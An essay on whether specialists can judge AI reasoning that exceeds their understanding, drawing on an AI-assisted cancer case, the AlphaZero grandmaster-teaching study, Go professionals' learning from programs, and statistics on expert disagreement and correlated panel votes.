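# Deferring to domain experts when AI reasoning exceeds expert understanding

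## The proposal to send AI reasoning to specialists

Expert evaluation of AI is the practice of asking people with advanced training in a field to judge an AI system's answers in that field and the reasons it gives for them. Developers, hospitals and regulators turn to these specialists, also called domain experts, because lay raters, who lack this training, often cannot tell a good medical or mathematical argument from a bad one. The practice makes sense as long as the specialist has more expertise than the AI system. But AI systems now outperform specialists on a growing number of tasks, and some of their results rest on reasoning that no specialist can follow, so it is less clear what a specialist's approval adds.

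A case from cancer medicine shows the practice under fairly favourable conditions. In early 2025, doctors in California found that Steve Brown, a technology entrepreneur, had a rare blood cancer related to multiple myeloma. In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, Brown describes building a group of AI agents on commercial language models and giving them his medical records. His oncologist had recommended the standard treatment, the antibody daratumumab with three other drugs, but its effect levelled off after a month. The agents suggested that he ask about switching at once to daratumumab plus venetoclax, a drug that US regulators have not approved for his disease. They suggested this because his cancer cells had the t(11;14) translocation, an exchange of pieces between chromosomes 11 and 14. Cancers with this change can respond poorly to the standard drugs and very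 well to venetoclax, which blocks a protein that keeps the cells alive.

A lay rater can look up each of these terms and check that the sentences fit together, but cannot tell from this whether the translocation justifies giving up a standard treatment after one month, or whether the agents have left out a danger. Brown did not want to rely on the AI alone, so he took its reasons to haematologists at several leading cancer centres, including the investigator who had proposed the first phase II trial of the combination. He now receives the two drugs and reports a complete response. The magazine labels his column anecdotal, and Brown heads a company whose app offers other patients similar help.

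### Why evaluators fail

An evaluator may fail to judge an AI's reasoning because a fact is missing, because there is too much to read, or because the reasoning depends on an idea the evaluator lacks. Specialist training directly addresses only the last of these problems.

Brown's illness is an example of a missing fact. Before his diagnosis he saw a cardiologist and a gastroenterologist, among others, and had about 100 tests, none of which explained his symptoms. His AI agents later disagreed about the exact diagnosis, but all of them recommended a serum free light chain test, which measures fragments of antibodies in the blood. The result confirmed light chain (AL) amyloidosis, a disease in which these fragments damage the organs. By Brown's account, a bone marrow biopsy had already revealed a related cancer, so the agents' suggestion was less impressive than it may sound. Training cannot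 replace a laboratory value that nobody has measured, although a haematologist is more likely than a lay rater to know which value to ask for. The haematologists also lacked facts when choosing a treatment. The investigator's trial had closed because too few eligible patients could enrol, so nobody had the comparison of treatments that it might have provided.

Software development shows how the volume of AI output can strain human review. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In the leading open-source AI projects they examined, code output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The three researchers expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They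 quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam has the training to read code. More reviewers, better tools or the close study of a sample would help here, while further expertise would help only so far as experts read faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar distinction within what it terms oversight capacity, between the ability to understand a process and the labour and tools available to control it. An organisation can also have both and still skip the review, to save money or through negligence.

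The remaining failure is a conceptual gap, where the evaluator lacks an idea that the AI's justification depends on, so more time or more facts alone would not help. In a small experiment that isolates this gap, researchers trained a neural network on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2) and then worked out how it reached its answers. The network used discrete Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, which nobody had taught it, to convert addition into rotation about a circle, rather than memorising the answers. Park (2026) points out in *Automation Without Understanding* that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure. The network was small and they could see every number inside it, but someone without the mathematics could have studied the same numbers for a year and learned little.

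Park's other example poses a bigger problem for the proposal. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The question belongs to discrete geometry, but the disproof used class field towers, which come from algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it so that their colleagues could understand it. A specialist who knew only discrete geometry would have been little better able to judge the argument than a lay rater. Choosing the right specialist therefore requires knowing which ideas the reasoning uses, and that may become clear only after someone has understood it.

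Specialist training was enough in this case because some mathematicians had already studied class field towers. If an idea were new to every field, specialists would first have to learn it from the machine. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters.

### Deference, understanding and opacity

Brown did not become a haematologist, and to the extent that he took the haematologists' word, he deferred to them. Deference is accepting a claim because a source better placed to know asserts it, without judging the reasons oneself. Patients routinely defer to clinicians, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats their trust as legitimate because it rests on the clinicians' training, experience and knowledge. People also rely on clocks and calculators, but usually without crediting them with expertise or responsibility.

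Under the proposal, the public defers to specialists, who judge the AI's reasoning. If the specialists merely trust the AI, the public is indirectly deferring to it. This is a practical worry because, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, evaluators are more likely to defer when they should not if they believe the system knows more than they do.

American rules on medical software include a version of the same division of labour. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm Covington lists the conditions in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The software must support a healthcare professional,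 which rules out tools that advise patients directly, as Brown's did. It must also be intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. This condition concerns the software's purpose and does not establish whether a particular doctor can follow the basis.

Deference passes on knowledge more easily than understanding. A traveller can learn that the next train arrives at 4:15 by being told. To understand why something is true, one has to grasp how the parts of the explanation depend on each other, well enough to draw new conclusions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen because they understand how engines work. A patient in Brown's position might know that venetoclax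 suits him, and might even repeat "because of the translocation", without knowing whether the same advice would hold for someone with a weaker heart.

Philosophers disagree about how far testimony can transmit understanding. Some hold that it can if the hearer already has the right "conceptual scaffolding". For example, a colleague can explain arriving late with the one word "traffic" because everyone present knows what traffic does. On this view, a specialist has the scaffolding needed to understand an AI's explanation, and a conceptual gap is a lack of it. A feeling of understanding is poor evidence that someone has the scaffolding. People often believe they know how a helicopter achieves lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be badly wrong. A lay rater's sense that an AI's explanation is clear is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

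Opacity is a property of a system or argument whose working people cannot follow, unlike a conceptual gap, which is a property of the evaluator. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophical study of the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, distinguishes strong opacity from weak. Opacity is strong when no human knows the principle at work or has any way to discover it. It is weak when a few experts know the principle, or when people could work it out with difficulty. The reasons for Brown's change of drugs were weakly opaque, so consulting haematologists was sensible. Consultation cannot remove strong opacity, because no expert knows the principle. The two can be hard to tell apart at first, because people may still be able to work out an argument that nobody has yet followed.

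An outcome check tests an AI's answer without requiring anyone to follow its reasoning. It compares the answer with a measurement or event that does not depend on that reasoning. Brown's blood test was an outcome check, because whether the light chains in his blood were abnormal did not depend on why the agents suspected it. Laboratory experiments can also serve as outcome checks. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposed existing drugs as treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The team then tested the proposals by experiment. Robin also suggested follow-up experiments and analysed the data, so the measurements were independent of its reasoning, but their interpretation was not entirely independent.

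Brown's recovery is a much weaker outcome check than his blood test. The agents advised that switching immediately would be better than waiting for the standard treatment to fail. One patient's recovery after switching cannot show what would have happened if he had waited.

### The argument for specialist evaluation

The case for relying on specialists comes down to five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

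1. Lay raters fail to judge advanced AI reasoning because they lack the concepts it uses.
2. Specialists have those concepts.
3. Whoever has the concepts can tell sound reasoning from unsound.
4. Specialists agree with one another closely enough for others to act on their verdict.
5. So the specialists' verdict gives everyone else good reason to accept the claim.

People who build evaluations make many of the same points. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a paper from the company Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that crowds of paid raters label simple images well but fail at tasks that need domain knowledge. They write that a novice reading an AI's answer about an illness might focus on its tone or length, while a clinician will check whether it judges the urgency correctly and separates established from contested practice. They also draw on the psychologists Daniel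 Kahneman and Gary Klein to limit premise 3. Expert intuition is trustworthy where the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Expertise tends to break down in long-range political forecasting, which lacks these features.

For premise 4, the same paper gives figures from a test on AI news reporting. Agreement between experts was 0.83 and 0.69 for source quality and 0.72 for neutrality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts applied written standards that the company had revised in light of earlier disagreements. The figures therefore show how closely specialists can agree when they share a procedure, not when each simply reads the same argument and gives an opinion.

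In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of truths about a domain, more than the vast majority of people do, and can use them to reach true answers to new questions. This definition makes premises 2 and 3 look almost secure, but outsiders see only whether someone has a reputation as an expert, not whether they meet the definition. Goldman also explains why premise 4 matters so much to premise 5. When two experts contradict each other, a novice has no opinions in the field good enough to decide between them and must look for other evidence about which to believe.

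Premise 1 still holds when an AI becomes better than the specialists at the task in question, because lay raters still lack the concepts. The other four premises become less certain, starting with 2 and 3. An AI that reasons better than the specialists may be using ideas that their field does not contain. Even where it uses familiar ideas, specialists may no longer be able to tell its best answers from its mistakes. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses computer chess as an example. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and their grades would have ranked programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess programs can be tested by playing each other, but most fields have no such contest. Manheim also imagines an AI that detects a cancer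 on a scan where no human can see one. The AI would be marked wrong if it were scored against the doctors' reading. The patient's later illness would correct the score, but only if someone checked. If doctors rejected a treatment as mistaken, no patient would receive it, so there would be no outcome to correct the score.

Premise 4 might remain true but be much less useful. Specialists with the same training can miss the same things, so the doctors in Manheim's example could all wrongly agree that the scan is clear.

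Premise 5 is difficult because it requires comparing the AI with the expert. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an AI model diagnosed real patients more accurately than physicians. Those involved in the study did not think the result justified replacing doctors, and one of them, Rodman, doubted that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Still, if the AI is right more often than the doctor on a given type of case, a patient needs a reason to side with the doctor when the two disagree. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) identifies one possible reason, which is that the person may have evidence the AI plausibly did not consider. A doctor who has examined the patient may have such evidence, even if the doctor's diagnoses are less accurate overall.

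## Whether specialists can learn the concepts they lack

Premise 2 of the argument for specialist evaluation is that specialists have the concepts an AI's reasoning uses. If they lack one, they might still be able to learn it. The most direct test of this is from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

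The researchers use H for human knowledge, including the abilities it supports, and M for the machine's. M−H is what only the machine knows. H covers what humanity as a whole knows, so it includes ideas that a particular reviewer may lack, such as the class field towers used in the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. If an idea is in M−H, no colleague can teach it to the reviewer.

M−H includes both new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge and entirely new knowledge. The first should be much easier to teach. How much of a chess program's knowledge falls outside H is uncertain. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be detected in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays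 at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, represented by a vector *v* that gives each activation a weight. The weighted sum of the activations is a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

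To find such vectors without human labels, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move. The search compares possible continuations of the game and settles on one. The researchers paired the chosen continuation with a worse one and solved the following problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the continuation AlphaZero chose and of the worse one. The constraint requires the concept to be more present in the chosen continuation. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small drives most of the weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

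The output is a vector of weights with no name or description. People can interpret it only through prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. In one prototype, most players would press the attack on a weakened enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

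Many of the vectors were of little use because they captured something players already knew or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, training it on some prototypes and testing it on others. Versions trained this way improved faster than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

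A second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the rest. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than patterns from human games did. About 18 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The novelty filter is a reasonable proxy for what people don't know, but it measures only what they have played, so it may count an idea as new even if grandmasters have considered it many times and rejected it.

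### Teaching four grandmasters

In the first phase of the human study, each grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They saw the same puzzles again in the second phase, with AlphaZero's continuations, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts in the third. Each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeated ones twice. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concepts in words.

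| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The paper reports that the fourth player gained 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 (44%) better than the printed 7 out of 15. With either score, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half.

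One of the concepts involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's position and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This led to the same position the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black's pawn was on h6. Three moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. With the pawn on h6, Black's king was exposed and White stood better, but the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

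The second puzzle for this concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before teaching and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that exactly what the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. They found statistical links to familiar ideas, such as gaining space, but these do not define the concept. The grandmaster seems to have learned to use a concept that neither the player nor the researchers could fully explain.

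This is a better sign of understanding than repeating an explanation would be, because the final puzzles were new. But the conceptual gap was fairly modest. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the combination surprised them. The study provides little evidence about whether an expert could learn an idea whose components were also unfamiliar.

Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues withhold the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders cannot tell whether a player who failed had misread the idea or found another good move. A better-known example of a concept that experts have not learned comes from Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a play on the fifth line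 from the edge that professionals had considered bad, according to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026). AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Within months professionals were experimenting with similar plays, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the general concept behind the move "is yet to be understood".

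### How much the chess study shows

All four grandmasters improved, but they had no control group, although the researchers did use a control when they taught the programs, some of which trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have improved partly because seeing a dozen counterintuitive solutions led them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that world-class players search for unusual ideas anyway, which is plausible but does not settle the matter. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the results, since each player solved so few.

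The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a total of 11 extra puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

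The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured the grandmasters' growing agreement with the program. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any human that its choice is usually a good guide to the best move, but an equally good alternative would have counted as an error. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

The study selected both its concepts and its participants, which makes the result harder to extend to other concepts and specialists. The grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Many of the 97.6% that failed this test were familiar or too narrow to matter, rather than beyond human reach, but the test would also have removed any deep idea that can't be taught by example. The grandmasters were also unusual, ranking in the top 0.004% of players worldwide. Schut and colleagues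 chose them because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn from M−H. Most specialists who review AI output in a hospital or a company are not at that frontier.

### What professional Go players learned

Go provides evidence from far more people over a much longer time. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

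Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the superhuman programs, the first original move of a game gave a chance of winning about 0.6 percentage points lower, on average, than other moves did. Afterwards the gap fell to about 0.1 points, while other moves also improved by 0.6 points.

Memorising the programs' moves probably helped professionals improve, but they also learned something they could apply to new positions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans play the move an AI would choose, which suggests some copying. But when Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar rise in quality. Play also improved in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, and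 between moves 21 and 50, where players cannot have memorised the positions because 99% of games have left every recorded sequence by move 21.

How the players learned matters for the proposal to rely on specialists. An earlier paper, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compares 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals across three periods. For about 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, players could study the moves of superhuman programs but could not query the programs about them. In October 2017, open-source programs became available that showed the estimated chance of winning after any move and how the game might continue. Players improved meaningfully only in this last period. The paper describes these displays as the AI's reasoning processes and takes the result as evidence that explanations help people learn. However, the programs did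 not explain in words why a move was good. They let a player try an alternative, see how its evaluation changed and repeat this thousands of times, which is closer to unlimited practice with immediate feedback than to reading an argument.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) helps. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The paper also describes a study in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players improving considerably more than older ones. For comparison, the Korean professionals' moves between 2014 and 2020 were on average about 3.5 points worse than the program's.

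Later games show a similar pattern of change followed by levelling off. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured strategic tension, which is how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one place affects several others. Tension in professional games began to rise after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still weaker than professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals now sustain positions nearly as entangled as those of the programs, but they handle them less well, making more errors as the fighting accumulates, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

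The best Go programs are still much stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games. No human has exceeded 3,900, and a human would lose essentially every game against it. Some of this difference comes from faster and deeper calculation, which can't be taught, so the conceptual gap is smaller than the ratings suggest. The human gains are also measured partly by KataGo's evaluations, and even superhuman Go programs have flaws.

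The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves from games involving elite players between 1985 and 2021. Play improved over most of the period, but they found no significant effect on the best players from the newer programs based on neural networks, which include AlphaZero's successors. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that under AlphaZero's influence "I have become a very different player in terms of style", though a new style doesn't necessarily produce better moves. Chess players may also have had less left to gain than Go players, because they had been training with an older kind of superhuman program since the mid-2000s.

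### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, partly because Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid having to describe the concepts. Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new language to describe them. Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want machines to follow. A good word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to be reusable. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar one. For example, if a network contains something that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative, calling it "sentiment" hides the cases in which it behaves differently.

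As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers representing those words. Two of the words stood for human concepts, the length of a response and the diversity of several responses, and gave users better control over both. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good response. Using it in a prompt shows people what kind of response the model rates highly. This is still far from teaching a doctor or a physicist an unfamiliar idea. Hewitt and colleagues say that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it, and that a useful new word has to name something just beyond what the learner already grasps.

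One objection to Hewitt and colleagues' proposal is that existing words are enough, since any concept can be described at length. They accept that this may be true but reply that long descriptions are hard to use and combine, as anyone who had to manage without the word "house" would find. The objection has more force for an evaluator than they allow, because someone deciding whether a single argument is sound can work with a clumsy description if it is accurate. Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to diverge once machines outperform people, because the machines will then be doing things that people do not yet know how to do.

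*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that language models can now explain their moves in English, and suggests that this could speed up human learning. It might, but English words carry human concepts. Schut and colleagues warn that any description in ordinary language will make a new idea resemble an old one. A specialist could recognise every term in an explanation and still come away with the nearest familiar idea instead of the one the AI used.

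Outside games, the larger obstacle may be a lack of examples with known answers. Chess has a precise measure of strength and an endless supply of positions, and Schut and colleagues chose it partly because new ideas are harder to validate in science or medicine. Steve Brown's disease was so rare that nobody could have shown his haematologists a dozen similar cases with the best treatment marked on each. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because mathematicians can study an AI's proof line by line and rewrite it in their own terms.

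### Learning a concept and judging it at first sight

The chess study supports a limited version of premise 2, that some leading specialists can learn some of the ideas they lack. It does not test premise 3, that a person who has the concepts can tell sound reasoning from unsound. The grandmasters studied only lines that AlphaZero had chosen, and they studied them as solutions, so they might have learned a mistaken idea equally well if it had come with the same authority. If the researchers had mixed in attractive plans that lose, they could have tested whether the teaching helped players reject bad ideas as well as find good ones.

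The grandmasters had to defer to AlphaZero before they could understand it. This was reasonable because AlphaZero's wins were already evidence of its strength. The grandmasters could take that assurance for granted, but a specialist reviewing an AI's argument is supposed to provide it.

In the study's first phase, the closest it comes to a first encounter, world champions found AlphaZero's continuation in only a quarter of the puzzles. Recognising a good move is easier than finding one, so they might have done better if they had been shown its moves and asked to judge them. AlphaGo's move 37 gives some reason to doubt this. It was a poor move by the standards professionals held at the time, and a panel of them grading it that afternoon could well have marked it as a mistake. Later professionals would grade it differently, but only after AlphaGo had won and professionals had spent years practising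 with similar programs, whereas a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI's advice about a patient may have a few days.

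## What specialists' verdicts show when specialists disagree

Steve Brown did not rely on one haematologist's opinion, and few people facing a serious decision would. When someone asks several specialists, premise 4 becomes important: that specialists agree closely enough for others to act on their verdict. Their agreement ranges from nearly complete to no better than chance. Even complete agreement can be weak evidence if the specialists all learned the same things.

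### How often specialists disagree

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies, with one slide per case. The pathologists classified each biopsy as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. The researchers compared the 6,900 readings with diagnoses that a panel of three experienced breast pathologists had agreed on. The readings matched the panel's diagnoses 75% of the time overall, with matches of 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for carcinoma in situ, but only 48% for atypia.

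Pathologists would disagree less about a typical patient, because the study deliberately included many difficult cases and the pathologists could not ask for more slides or a second opinion. But the panel found the cases hard too, and its three members all gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of them before discussion. The study measured agreement with the panel rather than what later happened to the patients, so it cannot show which pathologists were right.

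Specialists agree much less about which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model write 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field to judge them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers from the other pair 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

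Discussion alone did not improve agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 49% afterward. Agreement improved only for judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these were fewer than one in five. Baig and colleagues therefore built their test from strongly confident judgments in which one researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals.

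The 77% applies to cases where a confident researcher saw a large difference. Someone who asks a specialist which of two proposals is better should expect a figure closer to the original 53%. The ten researchers also sometimes judged work outside their own areas, so people with narrower expertise might agree more.

### Error, rival schools and partial views

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used language models to sort the disagreements by cause, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

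Some disagreement is random error, meaning the same specialist might have answered differently on another day. In 17% of the cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found the text confusing. Random error also seems common in pathology. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated a diagnosis of atypia only about half the time. Someone who must act on such a verdict should ask for another reading, preferably from a person who has not heard the first one.

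Other disagreements come from rival schools of thought. In 23% of the cases the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A careful second reading probably wouldn't resolve these disagreements, and another opinion may show only which school that specialist belongs to. It is more useful to find out what divides the schools. If they expect different things to happen, an experiment may show which is right. If they value different things, the person who has to live with the result can often choose, as a patient can choose between a longer life and milder side effects without a haematologist saying which matters more.

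Goldfarb and colleagues' process for grading AI answers allows for such disagreement, which they call "reasonable pluralism". They refer the question to a larger group of experts and, if the group cannot agree, take a majority vote. The grade may then depend on how many members of each school are in the group.

Specialists can also disagree because each understands a different part of the problem. In 9% of the cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. The AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture could have divided specialists in this way, since a geometer might doubt a step that a number theorist would recognise as standard. Counting votes is the wrong response here. If eight doctors approve a treatment and the ninth knows that it interacts badly with a drug the patient takes, the ninth should prevail. The specialists need to share what they know before anyone counts their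 opinions, although combining partial verdicts from several fields is difficult.

An outsider who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these causes apart, but can try to reduce two of them. Asking each specialist to look again should reduce random error, and giving them all the same information should reduce disagreements due to partial views. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to come from rival schools of thought.

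### What a majority is worth

Voting works well against random error, for reasons that the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785. Suppose nine experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that at least five of them are right is

P = Σ C(9, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 5 to *k* = 9

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* experts out of nine. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 27% of the time, and adding more experts makes things worse. A majority of 101 such experts would be right about 2% of the time.

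Competent people can be right less than half the time on questions that look familiar but have an unfamiliar answer. The Go professionals who would have called AlphaGo's 37th move a mistake were among the best players in the world. Accuracy can also be close to 50% in routine work. In the biopsy study, pathologists recognised atypia 48% of the time. If nine pathologists judged independently at that rate, a majority of them would recognise it about 45% of the time.

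The calculation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is rarely true of people who read the same textbooks. The cost is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

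*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts provide as much information as 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand experts would provide slightly less information than two independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide to votes, but correlation makes them less informative in a similar way.

### Why unanimity can mislead

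Shared training can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose nine experts are each right 70% of the time, whether they judge independently or follow something they all learned in training. If they always judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If half the time they all follow their training and so give the same answer, the correlation between any two experts' answers is 0.5, and the majority is right about 80% of the time.

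Suppose someone considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and all nine experts endorse it. If the experts were fully independent, the odds in favour of the claim would rise to about 2,000 to 1. In the model they rise only to about 2.5 to 1, barely above the 2.3 to 1 that a single expert would provide, because the nine were almost certainly repeating what they had learned. A vote of seven to two would be much stronger evidence, giving odds of about 70 to 1, because the split would show that the experts had judged independently.

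Real training does not switch on and off like this, but the model explains why unanimity is weaker evidence on some questions than on others. On questions like those a field has answered before, the shared lesson has usually been tested many times, and a unanimous panel is probably right. If the answer depends on an idea the field lacks, the lesson has not been tested in this way, but every panel member may still apply it. Their chance of being right may then fall below 50% just as their errors become most alike. A tenth expert with the same training would add almost no information. Checking the outcome would add more, and someone from another field might too.

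Written standards can have the same drawback. The experts in Goldfarb and colleagues' test on AI news reporting agreed closely when they applied shared criteria. Such criteria reduce careless mistakes, but a wrong criterion will affect every expert's verdict.

### When expert intuition is reliable

How an expert learned partly determines whether their chance of being right is nearer 70% or 40%. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting intuition: a regular environment and long practice with feedback. They agreed on these although Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly.

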